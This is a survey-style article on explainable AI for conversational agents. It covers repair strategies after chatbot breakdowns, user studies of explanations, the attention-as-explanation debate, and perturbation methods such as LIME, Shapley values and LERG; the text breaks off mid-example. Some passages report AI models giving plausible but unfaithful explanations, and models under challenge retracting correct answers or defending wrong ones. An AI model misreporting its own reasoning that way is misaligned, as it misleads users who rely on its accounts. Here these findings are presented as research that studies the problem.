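# Explainable AI for conversational agents: the methods tried and how users judge them

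## What can be explained about a chatbot's reply?

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that converses with a person in text or speech. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Early chatbots hardly needed it. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, matched patterns in the user's sentence and put the user's own words into a template, so its builder could trace any reply by hand. Most chatbots now run on language models, which are neural networks that write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Each sentence they write depends on billions of numbers, too many for anyone to trace by hand.

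### How the main designs produce a reply

An intent-based chatbot, a design common in customer service, sorts each message into one of a fixed list of purposes ("lost card", "opening hours") and gives the reply that a person wrote in advance for that purpose. The user cannot see the list, the score each purpose received, or the cut-off below which the program asks the user to rephrase. A developer can look all of this up, so the main problem is deciding what to show the user.

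Researchers began to train neural reply generators on large collections of conversations in the 2010s. These generators compose each reply word by word rather than looking it up in a list. No single part of the neural network determines the reply, and even the developer sees only numbers when inspecting the network.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents from the web or a company's files, then writes its answer from them. Users often get links, but they do not learn which documents the search left out, which passage each sentence rests on, or where the model filled a gap from its training. According to *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a paper on how chatbots display their sources, conversational interfaces blur the boundaries between retrieval, interpretation and judgement. A chatbot's answer combines all three, whereas a list of search results leaves interpretation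 and judgement to the reader.

Some language models write an intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before the final answer, and some products display it. The model generates the trace by the same process as the answer, and the trace does not show the computation behind each word. It is therefore not guaranteed to reveal the model's inner workings, although *Watching AI Think* (2026), which examines how users perceive such displays, treats it as a view of them.

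### What a user might want to know

Suppose a traveller tells a railway's chatbot that she will bring a bicycle, then asks about ticket prices and seat reservations. Some messages later, she asks whether she can take the 8:15 tomorrow. The chatbot says she cannot and that the first train she can take is the 9:40. She asks, "And with a folding one?" The chatbot replies that it did not understand the question.

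She will probably want to know first why the chatbot ruled out the 8:15. An explanation could cite the bicycle and a rule against bicycles in the rush hour. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of user studies, lists several related types of question. A why-not question would ask why the chatbot did not offer the 8:45, and a what-if question would ask what it would have answered without the bicycle.

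The user's message about the folding bicycle led to a breakdown, which means the chatbot failed to identify what she wanted. She needs to know where the processing went wrong so that she can decide whether to rephrase. Rephrasing would fix the problem if the program did not connect "one" with the bicycle mentioned several messages earlier, but it would waste her time if the program had no entry for folding bicycles.

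She may also ask where the information came from. The chatbot could name the timetable and the page of bicycle rules, with their dates, so that she can check the facts. This would not tell her why the system picked those two sources.

A chatbot's confidence in its reply is hard to interpret. A model may give a sentence a high probability because the information is explicit in a timetable it retrieved, or only because the wording is common. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), all participants thought it important to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confident" in many different ways and often expected to learn how the system had arrived at its score.

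Finally, the chatbot may have filled in details about the traveller, for example that her bicycle is full-size or that she leaves from the station she named at the start. *AI and My Values* (2026) summarises work by Jain and colleagues, who displayed such details on the screen and separated what the chatbot had inferred from what it had assumed. The display made the chatbot more usable and gave users a more accurate picture of its state.

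People often want more than one of these explained. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, young people who tested a mental-health chatbot liked seeing how it had interpreted their words, why it had picked out certain details, and which research supported each step towards a recommendation. They felt able to decide for themselves whether the chatbot was right, though that doesn't show they would have caught a mistake.

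### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Each of the railway explanations is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one reply rather than the whole model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "explainability" only for the causes of particular outputs and "interpretability" for how language models work in general, but many researchers use the two words interchangeably.

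*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on explaining language software, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the output. Its plausibility is how well it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful.

For example, suppose the railway chatbot justifies its refusal by saying, "Bicycles are not allowed on trains before nine." The rule exists and the traveller has a bicycle, so she is satisfied with the explanation. But the model actually answered no because the system had fetched last year's timetable, which didn't include the 8:15 because that train wasn't running yet.

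The railway's engineers can find this out by perturbation, which means changing part of the input and watching the output. They delete the message about the bicycle and run the conversation again, and the answer is still no. This test is not enough, because the rule and the missing train could each have caused a refusal on its own. So they restore the message and swap in the current timetable. The chatbot now offers the 8:15 whether or not the passenger mentions a bicycle. The explanation described the railway's rule correctly, but the rule was not why the chatbot refused. As long as everyone believes the explanation, nobody will replace the old timetable, and the next passenger without a bicycle will get a wrong answer.

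The traveller could not have discovered any of this by reading the explanation more carefully. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They reason that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings can only measure plausibility.

Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights, by design, have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an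 explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

Trust is a user's belief that the system will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the system's answer, which researchers can observe in the user's behaviour. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance.

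An increase or decrease in trust can therefore be good or bad. Suppose the railway chatbot gets eight answers out of ten right. A passenger who accepts all ten overrelies twice. A warier passenger who rejects both wrong answers and three of the right ones never overrelies, but ends up with five correct answers instead of eight. *Why we believe chatbots*, a paper on chatbot design, attributes misplaced trust partly to the interface, because a polished answer with no sign of uncertainty suggests that the user has nothing left to do.

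### Why a reply is harder to explain than a label

Many standard methods for local explanation have worked well on classification, where a model picks one label from a short list. If a model labels a film review as negative, a method can give each word an attribution score, a number for how much that word contributed to the label. A review of M words yields M scores, which a reader can check against common sense, since a word like "dull" should score high.

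Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, describe what changes when the output is a reply. Let x be the input and y₁ to y_N the words of the reply. The model gives the whole reply the probability

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1}).

Each word in a reply depends on the input and on the words the model has already written. For example, once the railway chatbot has written "No", naming a later train is a natural way to continue. For a reply of N words, the M scores become a table of M × N scores, one for each pair of an input word and an output word.

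The number of possible outputs is also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten pieces. Even if most are gibberish, many would work as an answer to the traveller, such as "Sorry, not with a bicycle" or "You'll need the 9:40". It is therefore unclear whether an explanation should account for the refusal or for the wording. Chatbots also often choose at random among likely continuations, so the same question can produce different replies. Tuan and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the probability that the model assigns to a reply written by a person. This gives them a fixed reply to explain, but users want to know about the reply they received.

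A chatbot's reply is often linked only indirectly to the user's message, whereas in translation almost every word of the output corresponds to some word of the input. Tuan and colleagues give the example of "How are you today?" answered with "Good. Thank you for asking." "Good" responds to "How are you", though no word in the answer translates a word in the question.

In a longer conversation, the words that most affected a reply may be in a much earlier message. The traveller's question about the 8:15 does not mention a bicycle, so a method that scores only her latest message cannot find the earlier mention of one. A method that scores the whole history can find it, but must also score many other words, including those in the chatbot's own earlier replies. An error in one of those replies can produce a bad answer several turns later, when the user has forgotten it.

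### Explaining a chatbot, or explaining with one

People also use chatbots to explain other systems. For example, a bank customer may ask a chatbot about the score a separate model gave their loan application. The loan model is then the system being explained, and a faithful answer reports how it reached the score. Even a faithful answer may not tell the customer how the chatbot produced it. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* names hallucination (made-up content), conflict avoidance and oversimplification as ways the chatbot can go wrong. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) surveys the use of language models to explain other systems, and *Beyond one-shot explanations* reviews systems that let users question a model in dialogue.

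Surveys often combine research on explaining a chatbot's own behaviour with research on using chatbots to explain other things. The review closest to the subject is Kovari's *Explainable AI chatbots towards XAI ChatGPT* (2025), in the journal *Heliyon*. Kovari searched the Scopus database in July 2024 for work that mentioned chatbots or ChatGPT together with explainability, and kept 29 papers. Some concern a chatbot's own behaviour, such as an experiment by Joshi and colleagues on how much a holiday-planning agent should explain. Others use ChatGPT to explain a machine-learning model for product design, or build a language-model tool for explaining heart diagnoses. One fits neither group, because it applies explainable methods to researchers' opinions about ChatGPT.

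The review's article counts are also inconsistent. It gives the starting number as 126 in one place and 115 in another, and neither leaves 29 after the 80 exclusions it lists. Kovari concludes that explanations raise trust and satisfaction, but largely repeats the conclusions of the papers reviewed, without giving effect sizes. The review is more useful as a list of what people have tried than as evidence that it worked. Kovari does identify long, multi-round conversations as an overlooked challenge.

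Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Practice*, survey explainable language processing by field of application, from medicine to human resources. They give chatbots a short section and a table of seven papers. Most of the datasets in that table contain film reviews, news articles or product ratings, and few contain conversations. Mohammadi and colleagues also suggest that because OpenAI's GPT-4o grasps context better, it might ease some problems of explainability, but this confuses improving a chatbot's answers with explaining them.

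Zhang and colleagues pay the most attention to users. They collected 100 articles containing 121 user studies. Two-thirds of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, and only four of the interfaces were chatbots. They last searched for articles in January 2024, before reasoning traces became common in chatbots.

Two reviews from 2026 have a narrower scope. Li, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Exploring Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning in Educational Conversational Agents*, cover programming education, where they find no standard way to evaluate such systems. *LLM Self-Explanations as Design Material* offers a preliminary classification of the explanations language models give of their own outputs. Researchers routinely vary the length, tone, confidence and structure of these explanations, but they name these properties inconsistently, which makes it hard to compare findings about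 what affects users.

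## Can a chatbot explain why it misunderstood?

When the railway's chatbot failed to understand the traveller's question about a folding bicycle, its reply didn't help her decide what to type next. An intent-based chatbot could give a more useful reply, because it has just computed the numbers that led to the failure.

### How the program registers a breakdown

An intent is one of the purposes on the chatbot's fixed list. When a message arrives, a classifier (a program trained on example messages) gives every intent a confidence score. If the highest score reaches a threshold the developer chose, the chatbot sends the prewritten reply for that intent. Otherwise, it registers a breakdown.

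*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank customer who asks to add a daughter to a credit card. The chatbot treats this as a request to add a credit card. With a threshold of 0.40, for instance, the classifier might give "add a credit card" a score of 0.35, "add an authorised user" 0.28 and "report a lost card" 0.10. The first intent might score highest because the words "add" and "card" are common in its example messages. The best guess is wrong, but because its score is below the threshold, the program can detect that it may have misunderstood.

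With a threshold of 0.30, the chatbot would have started adding a new card without indicating a problem. A higher threshold prevents some of these mistakes but also makes the chatbot reject messages it had matched correctly. No threshold catches every error, because a wrong intent can score highly. The chatbot can therefore explain only the misunderstandings it detects.

Reinkemeier and Gnewuch (2022), in *Designing Effective Conversational Repair Strategies for Chatbots*, give figures from three working chatbots at a large insurance company. The chatbots had more than 300 prewritten answers. Customer messages received scores from 0 to 1.15, and 5,668 of the 21,736 messages, about one in four, fell below the company's fairly strict threshold of 0.4.

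### Eight responses to one breakdown

Ashktorab and colleagues compared eight things a chatbot could do after the credit-card breakdown. The last three in the table are explanations, which they adapted from research on classifiers that sort documents by topic.

| Strategy | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Top response | Sends the reply for its best guess, with no warning |
| Repeat | Says it did not understand and repeats its opening prompt |
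| Confirmation | Asks whether the customer wants to add a credit card |
| Options | Lists the likeliest intents, with "none of the above" as a way out |
| Defer | Passes the customer to a human agent |
| Keyword highlighting | Marks "add" and "card" in the customer's message as the words behind its guess |
| Keyword confirmation | Names its guess and the keywords in a new message and asks whether it is right |
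| Words not understood | Marks the words it could not recognise |

Highlighting keywords shows the customer which words caused the misunderstanding, and marking unrecognised words shows which ones to replace. But the customer needs the phrase "authorised user", which neither explanation provides. A list of options can provide it if the right intent is among the chatbot's top few guesses.

The researchers scripted 48 conversations rather than building a working chatbot, combining the eight strategies with three settings (banking, shopping and travel) and two outcomes. The fictional customer's second attempt succeeded in half of the conversations and led to another breakdown in the other half. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 203 crowd workers read the conversations in pairs with the same setting and outcome, chose the chatbot they preferred and gave a reason.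 Each person made eight comparisons that counted, 1,624 in all, plus two attention checks. Another 137 people failed the checks.

To turn these choices into a ranking, Ashktorab and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each strategy i a strength aᵢ and assumes that

P(i preferred to j) = aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ).

A strategy with three times the strength of another should win three comparisons out of four. The model finds the strengths that best fit the observed choices.

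Users preferred being offered options to each of the other seven strategies, and the differences were statistically significant. Marking the words the chatbot did not understand came second, and users significantly preferred it to every strategy except options and keyword confirmation. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that people generally favoured the explanations, but this holds mainly for marking the words not understood, since neither keyword design significantly beat the plain "repeat" strategy.

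People liked options because they were quick and saved typing. They said the explanations helped them rephrase and taught them how to talk to the chatbot, and one participant valued the "insight into the logic behind the bot's responses". Others found the highlighting ugly or mistook the highlighted words for links. Some thought a chatbot looked less competent when it said it did not know simple words.

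The ranking of repair strategies depended on whether the second attempt succeeded. Passing the customer to a human came last when it did and second when it didn't. The top-response and repeat strategies did better in the successful conversations, presumably because a customer who gets the right answer on the next try needs little help.

The script limits what these preferences can show about explanations. The fictional customer typed the same second message whatever the chatbot had done, so an explanation could not help the customer write a better one. The researchers also chose the highlighted words themselves, whereas a working system has to estimate which words mattered and may highlight the wrong ones.

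### Showing where a request failed

In *ChatrEx* (2021), Khurana, Alamzadeh and Chilana argued that highlighted words are not enough when the task is complicated. They built prototype chatbots for Google Sheets. After a breakdown, the user could ask how the chatbot had processed the request and where it had failed.

One of the two designs explains the misunderstanding inside the chat window. It uses green to show examples of the parts of the request that the chatbot recognised, then marks the part that failed in red. Beside the failed part, it lists similar functions, each with a percentage for how well it matches the request. The other design shrinks the chat window and takes the user on a tour of the spreadsheet, highlighting the relevant menus and columns.

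Khurana and colleagues compared these with a chatbot that highlighted keywords and one that offered only web links. Fourteen people used all four chatbots, trying two tasks with each. The researchers designed every task to fail. Some requests were impossible for the chatbot, such as a graph of the Euclidean distance between two columns. Others were ambiguous, such as a "predicted trend", which could refer to several forecasting functions. The table shows how many of the 14 participants judged each chatbot favourably.

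| Judgement | Spreadsheet tour | Examples in chat | Keyword highlighting | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 12 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Clear how the chatbot works | 14 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Clear why the breakdown occurred | 12 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Clear what to do next | 11 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Trustworthy | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Khurana and colleagues report that all five differences are significant, using chi-square tests with N = 56. These tests assume 56 independent ratings, but 14 people gave four ratings each, and one person's ratings are likely to be related, since someone who rates one chatbot generously may rate them all generously. The reported p-values are therefore unreliable. The gap in usefulness between the new designs and no explanation is still hard to dismiss, but the gap between the new designs and keyword highlighting is a difference of three or four people.

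The figures for understanding are also the participants' own judgements. The researchers asked people to explain each breakdown in their own words but do not report how many explanations were correct. No one had to finish a task, so the experiment cannot show whether people recovered from breakdowns more often.

The new designs may also have succeeded because they suggested functions the user could try. The keyword-highlighting chatbot did not, and one participant complained about this. Another trusted the new designs because they gave both explanations and suggestions. As in the credit-card study, people may have valued being told what to do next more than learning what had gone wrong.

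In *Less is More or More is Better?*, a customer service study by Benner, Janson and Tan (2025), messages that focused on what the customer could do significantly improved people's view of the recovery and the service, while messages that only explained the problem had limited benefit. *Troubleshooting Conversations*, a short experimental paper, also found that suggesting what the user might have meant made a chatbot seem more accurate and likeable.

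### What goes wrong in real customer service

To give useful advice, a chatbot has to distinguish between causes of failure. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch sorted the insurer's 5,668 failed messages by their length, the share of words unknown to the program, and how much meaning the words carried. They found four groups:

- Brief messages made up 44%. They averaged four words and often lacked context, like the one-word message "fear".
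- Specific messages made up 33%. These were clear single questions, but many were probably outside the chatbot's scope.
- Elaborated messages made up 13%. They averaged 22 words and often buried the request in background detail.
- Cryptic messages made up 9%. They contained serious typing errors or were in another language, and the program did not know 83% of their words.

Ashktorab's participants liked best the explanation that marked unknown words. These figures suggest that it suits cryptic messages but is less useful for the other groups, where the program already recognised about 95% of the words. Likewise, the railway's chatbot may have recognised every word of the traveller's question but had no answer to it.

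Reinkemeier and Gnewuch propose that the chatbot identify the type of failure and then send a matching message. Someone who wrote a long message might see "Please try again with only a few keywords" instead of a general apology. They take the idea from research on human conversation, in which people try to keep their shared effort low. On a bad phone line, for example, saying "I didn't hear the last word" saves the other person from repeating the whole sentence.

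The same two researchers then tested collaborative repair, in which the customer and the chatbot work together to resolve a breakdown. Their paper appeared in *MIS Quarterly*, and the University of Passau's *New Publication in MISQ on the Design of Chatbot Interactions* describes a field experiment with a major insurer's customer-service chatbot, in which customers were randomly assigned to conditions. The results suggest that collaborative repair resolves more breakdowns and softens their effect on customers. This is stronger evidence than a preference between scripted conversations, because the customers had real problems to solve. However, the experiment tested the repair strategy as a whole and did not isolate the effect of explaining the failure.

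Sometimes the best repair involves no explanation. *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 conversations with a Dutch public-transport chatbot and found breakdowns in 69. It then compared three repairs in an experiment with 150 people. Trust in the chatbot was highest when it passed the customer to a human, lower when it offered options, and lowest when it asked the customer to repeat the question. Ashktorab's participants had preferred options to a human agent, but they viewed the human more favourably when the first repair failed. The transport chatbot's conversations seem closer to that situation of repeated failure, with 117 repair attempts across those 69 conversations.

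### When a language model does not notice

The credit-card and spreadsheet studies apply to an older kind of chatbot. Their explanations depend on a list of intents with a score for each, and a language model has no such list. It can write a fluent reply to almost any message, including one it has misinterpreted. Unless a developer adds a separate check, there is no low score to trigger a request to rephrase, so a misunderstanding is more likely to reach the user as a confident but wrong answer.

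Language models can fail to point out that a question has no answer. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics problems and 2,600 that had no definite answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. The models solved between 85% and 98% of the solvable problems. On the others, the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, said there was no answer 45% of the time, and a DeepSeek model did so only 18% of the time. The researchers had told the models to mark a final answer, which may have encouraged them to produce one. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors, so these rates may not hold for current chatbots.

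Many of the wrong answers did mention a problem with the question, from 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are rough estimates, because the automatic tool that labelled the answers was only about 75% accurate. A reader who gets both a warning and an unjustified number may remember only the number.

People in conversation usually check that they have understood each other by asking a question, repeating a detail or saying "right". Linguists call this grounding. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to do this, and often responded as if understanding were already shared. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of real conversation logs, found that early failures of grounding made later ones more likely.

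Some failures occur without the chatbot misreading a request. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes a planning assistant that asked several questions at once and then treated the user's first message as the complete answer. It also kept to its own agenda when the user's circumstances called for something else. No keyword caused these problems, so highlighting words could not explain them. The user would need to know the assistant's goal and how it had interpreted the last message.

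### Asking first

A chatbot can try to prevent misunderstandings by asking questions before it answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one good recommendation and two that broke a requirement in the written brief. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

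Users were more likely to accept an error if it lay in a part of the task that a question had covered. In the scenario about a smart lock that must be installed within a week, the assistant could ask whether the user wants to fit the lock or hire someone, follow that preference, and still recommend an installation that misses the deadline. The user sees that the answer follows their preference and may assume the rest is right too.

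These errors were hard to spot in any case. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. The clarifying questions improved users' experience and gave the assistant more information, but they also increased overreliance. Participants' general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this increase.

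### Explaining an error afterwards

If the user catches an error, the chatbot can apologise and explain what caused it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of apology in a study of 162 people, *Who's Sorry Now*. The rote apology was "I'm sorry", the empathic one acknowledged the inconvenience or harm, and the explanatory one gave a cause. The same correction followed each apology.

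Participants read about a fictional user, Alice, who received one of three faulty answers. The chatbot gave her the wrong time for a restaurant booking, cited an article that did not exist, or suggested nursing or teaching when she said she liked solving problems in a team. For each error, every participant saw all the pairs of apologies and chose between the two in each pair.

People preferred the explanatory apology overall, but its advantage depended on the error. For the booking, where the chatbot attributed the error to a difference in time zones, people significantly preferred the explanation to both alternatives. For the stereotyped career advice, they preferred the empathetic apology, and the explanation did no better than a bare "I'm sorry". The chatbot had explained its assumption by citing biases in its training data, which some participants took as an excuse. For the invented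 article, no differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

About half of the reasons people gave for choosing an explanatory apology mentioned the explanation itself. People who rejected one most often complained that it contained unnecessary information (19%) and that it made excuses or shifted the blame (12%).

The explanation for the invented article was that the chatbot writes from patterns in its training data without checking facts. That could be said of almost any error a language model makes, so Alice still doesn't know why this request produced an invented article or whether the replacement is any safer. The time-zone explanation is more useful because she can check the booking's time zone.

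In all three stories, Alice found the error herself and the chatbot's correction was right. The experiment therefore measured which apology people like once the problem is solved, not whether an explanation helps them notice an error or judge the next answer. The researchers also wrote the explanations, so the experiment did not test whether a language model can identify the cause of its own mistake.

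A model may even retract a correct answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked the model "Are you sure?" after each answer. The DeepSeek model then kept only 57% of its correct answers to the solvable problems. GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers, but also about three-quarters of its wrong ones. So when a user challenges a chatbot, it may explain a mistake it didn't make or defend a wrong answer.

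## Which words in the conversation shaped the reply?

A chatbot that generates its own replies has no intent scores, but researchers can estimate how much each word or earlier message contributed to a reply. Some use attention weights, which the network already computes. Others remove parts of the conversation and measure how the probability of the reply changes.

### Reading the attention weights

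A neural network represents each word or message as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Before it writes the next word of a reply, it has to combine the vectors of what came before, and attention lets some of them count more than others. The network compares a query vector, which represents the reply so far, with the vector hᵢ of each earlier item and computes a match score sᵢ. It then turns the scores into weights and uses the weights to form an average, c:

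aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_T))

c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_T h_T

The attention weights are positive and sum to 1. Suppose the railway's chatbot gives a match score of 2 to the traveller's message about her bicycle, 1 to the one about ticket prices and 0 to the one about seat reservations. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A developer can shade the three messages in proportion to these weights, so attention looked like an explanation that the model already provided.

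Xing, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Recurrent Attention Network for Response Generation*, built a chatbot that assigns attention weights to past messages and to the words within each one. A display can therefore show which message the chatbot weighted most heavily, and which words within it. *Evaluating and Improving Context Attention Distribution on Multi-Turn Response Generation* (2022) compares static attention, which weights the past messages once by reference to the latest one, with dynamic attention, which computes new weights for every word of the reply. Static attention gives the user one shaded conversation for the whole reply, while dynamic attention gives a different one for each word, which is more precise but harder to read.

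*Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) applied attention to chatbots that look things up, such as an in-car assistant. The program's memory holds every word of the conversation and a set of stored facts, each in three parts, such as (The Westin, distance, 5 miles). For each word of the reply, the program reads this memory several times, and each reading adjusts the query for the next. If the largest attention weight in the last reading falls on a fact or a word from the conversation, the program copies that fact or word into the reply. If it falls on a special marker, the program takes a word from its general vocabulary instead.

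Madotto and colleagues displayed these weights for a reply that gave the address of a parking garage. For the address itself, the weight fell on the stored fact that contained it, and for the word "is", it fell on the marker.

This display is faithful on one point, because the weights determine which word the program copies. If the assistant gives a wrong address, an engineer can see which entry it came from. That is useful because the system often gets such details wrong. Its best version scored 33.4 out of 100 for naming the right places, times and events in the in-car conversations. But the display does not show why the query matched that entry, or explain the words that the program did not copy.

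### The dispute over attention

Most networks do not copy words in this way. A weight only sets how much one vector contributes to an average, which the network then processes further. The vector may also contain information about neighbouring words, because many networks of the 2010s were recurrent, meaning they read a text in order and carried information forward from word to word. A high weight on one word might therefore reflect the words around it.

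Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. Their models classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much it changes when a word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention agreed only modestly with gradients (0.37) and with leave-one-out scores (about 0.30). On posts about hockey and baseball, all the values were below 0.15. With a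 simpler model that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65, which suggests that the mixing of neighbouring words is part of the problem. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a perfect standard, but the two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

The researchers then looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative review, the model's original weights fell mainly on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". Another set fell mainly on "was", yet the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative. Someone who saw only the second set would draw a different conclusion about why the model rated the review as negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

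Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but disputed the experiment with substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using components trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed these components and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. A classifier that reduces 179 words to one number can also reach that number in many ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention provides one of several possible explanations.

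They proposed four tests of their own:

- They forced the model to weight all words equally. On two sets of news texts this barely lowered its performance, so attention was doing little there and could not explain much.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary normally. On short film reviews the weights were stable. On one class of hospital records they varied so much that finding very different substitute weights was unremarkable.
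- They trained a complete model to give similar outputs with different weights. It succeeded, but its weights differed less from the originals than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
- They gave fixed weights to a much simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours, and measured how well it classified.

The table shows the F1 scores from the test with the simpler model. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 means perfect classification.

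| Weights used by the simpler model | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Weights from the model trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped most, so they were not arbitrary. But on anaemia records, the weights from the model trained to differ did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

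This test shows that attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model's output depended on them. "Waste" suggests a negative review to any reader, but a model could give it a high weight and still base its prediction on other information in the same vector. Wiegreffe and Pinter weakened the argument from substitute weights, but the poor agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores still stands.

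Neither team tested a chatbot's replies, and Wiegreffe and Pinter studied only choices between two labels. They did notice that shuffling the attention weights disturbed the output more in Jain and Wallace's most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles. A chatbot chooses each word of its reply from a large vocabulary, so substitute weights that give the same output may be harder to find for replies too.

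### Attention in language models

Current language models are transformers, which have many layers, each containing several attention units called heads. Every head computes its own weights, so a single word of a reply has hundreds or thousands of sets of weights. In the upper layers, the weights apply to vectors that already combine information from many words. A developer who wants a single shaded text has to decide how to combine all these weights.

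The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged that the debate over attention was "unlikely to be resolved soon". Researchers have since made progress on a narrower question, whether attention predicts how the reply changes when they remove part of the input. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers. This average identified influential sentences almost as well as their own text-removal method with Meta's Llama-3-8B, but did poorly with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Developers therefore have to test whether attention is informative for each new model.

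*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced AT2, a method that uses experiments that remove parts of the text to learn how much each attention head's weights should count. Once it has learned this for a model, AT2 can use the attention weights alone to estimate how removing a piece of text would affect the reply.

### LIME and the Shapley value

Perturbation requires only a network's output probabilities, not access to its internals. Researchers commonly used two general methods, LIME and the Shapley value, to explain classifiers before turning to dialogue.

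LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many copies of the input with some words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that adds up a score for every word present. Let x̃ be an altered input, and let zᵢ be 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it is not. LIME chooses the scores φᵢ that make the average of

(P(y | x̃) − φ₁z₁ − φ₂z₂ − … − φ_M z_M)²

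as small as possible, with more importance for copies that are close to the original. The formula does not have to describe the model in general. It only has to approximate how the model behaves for inputs similar to this one.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payment among players who earned it together. Here the players are the M words of the input, and the payment is the probability of the output. The score of word i is

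φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ P(y | S and i) − P(y | S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. In other words, imagine adding the words to an empty input one at a time, and record how much the probability changes when word i arrives. Its score is the average change over all possible orders. An input of 20 words has about a million subsets, so in practice researchers use a random sample.

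Both methods are hard to apply to dialogue because a reply is a sequence of choices, not a single label. If a developer treats each word of the reply as a separate classification, the scores are not comparable between words. Suppose that removing "bicycle" from the traveller's message lowers the probability of one reply word from 0.90 to 0.45 and of another from 0.02 to 0.001. Judged by the differences, 0.45 and 0.019, "bicycle" seems to matter far more for the first word, even though that word's probability only halved while the second word's fell to a twentieth. Tuan and colleagues point out that a large difference may simply reflect a high starting probability.

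### Scoring pairs of words with LERG

Tuan and colleagues therefore developed LERG (local explanation of response generation), which measures relative changes. It gives a score Φᵢⱼ to each pair of input word xᵢ and reply word yⱼ, and has two variants.

LERG_L adapts LIME. Instead of predicting the probability of yⱼ from the altered input, it predicts the ratio of that probability to the original one. LERG_S adapts the Shapley value by averaging changes in the logarithm of the probability:

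Φᵢⱼ = average over x̃ of [ log P(yⱼ | x̃ with xᵢ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log P(yⱼ | x̃ without xᵢ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ].

For a worked example of LERG_S, take the railway chatbot's reply word "No" and suppose that only two input words affect it.

| Input words present | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| "8:15" only | 0.04 |
| "bicycle" only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.40 |
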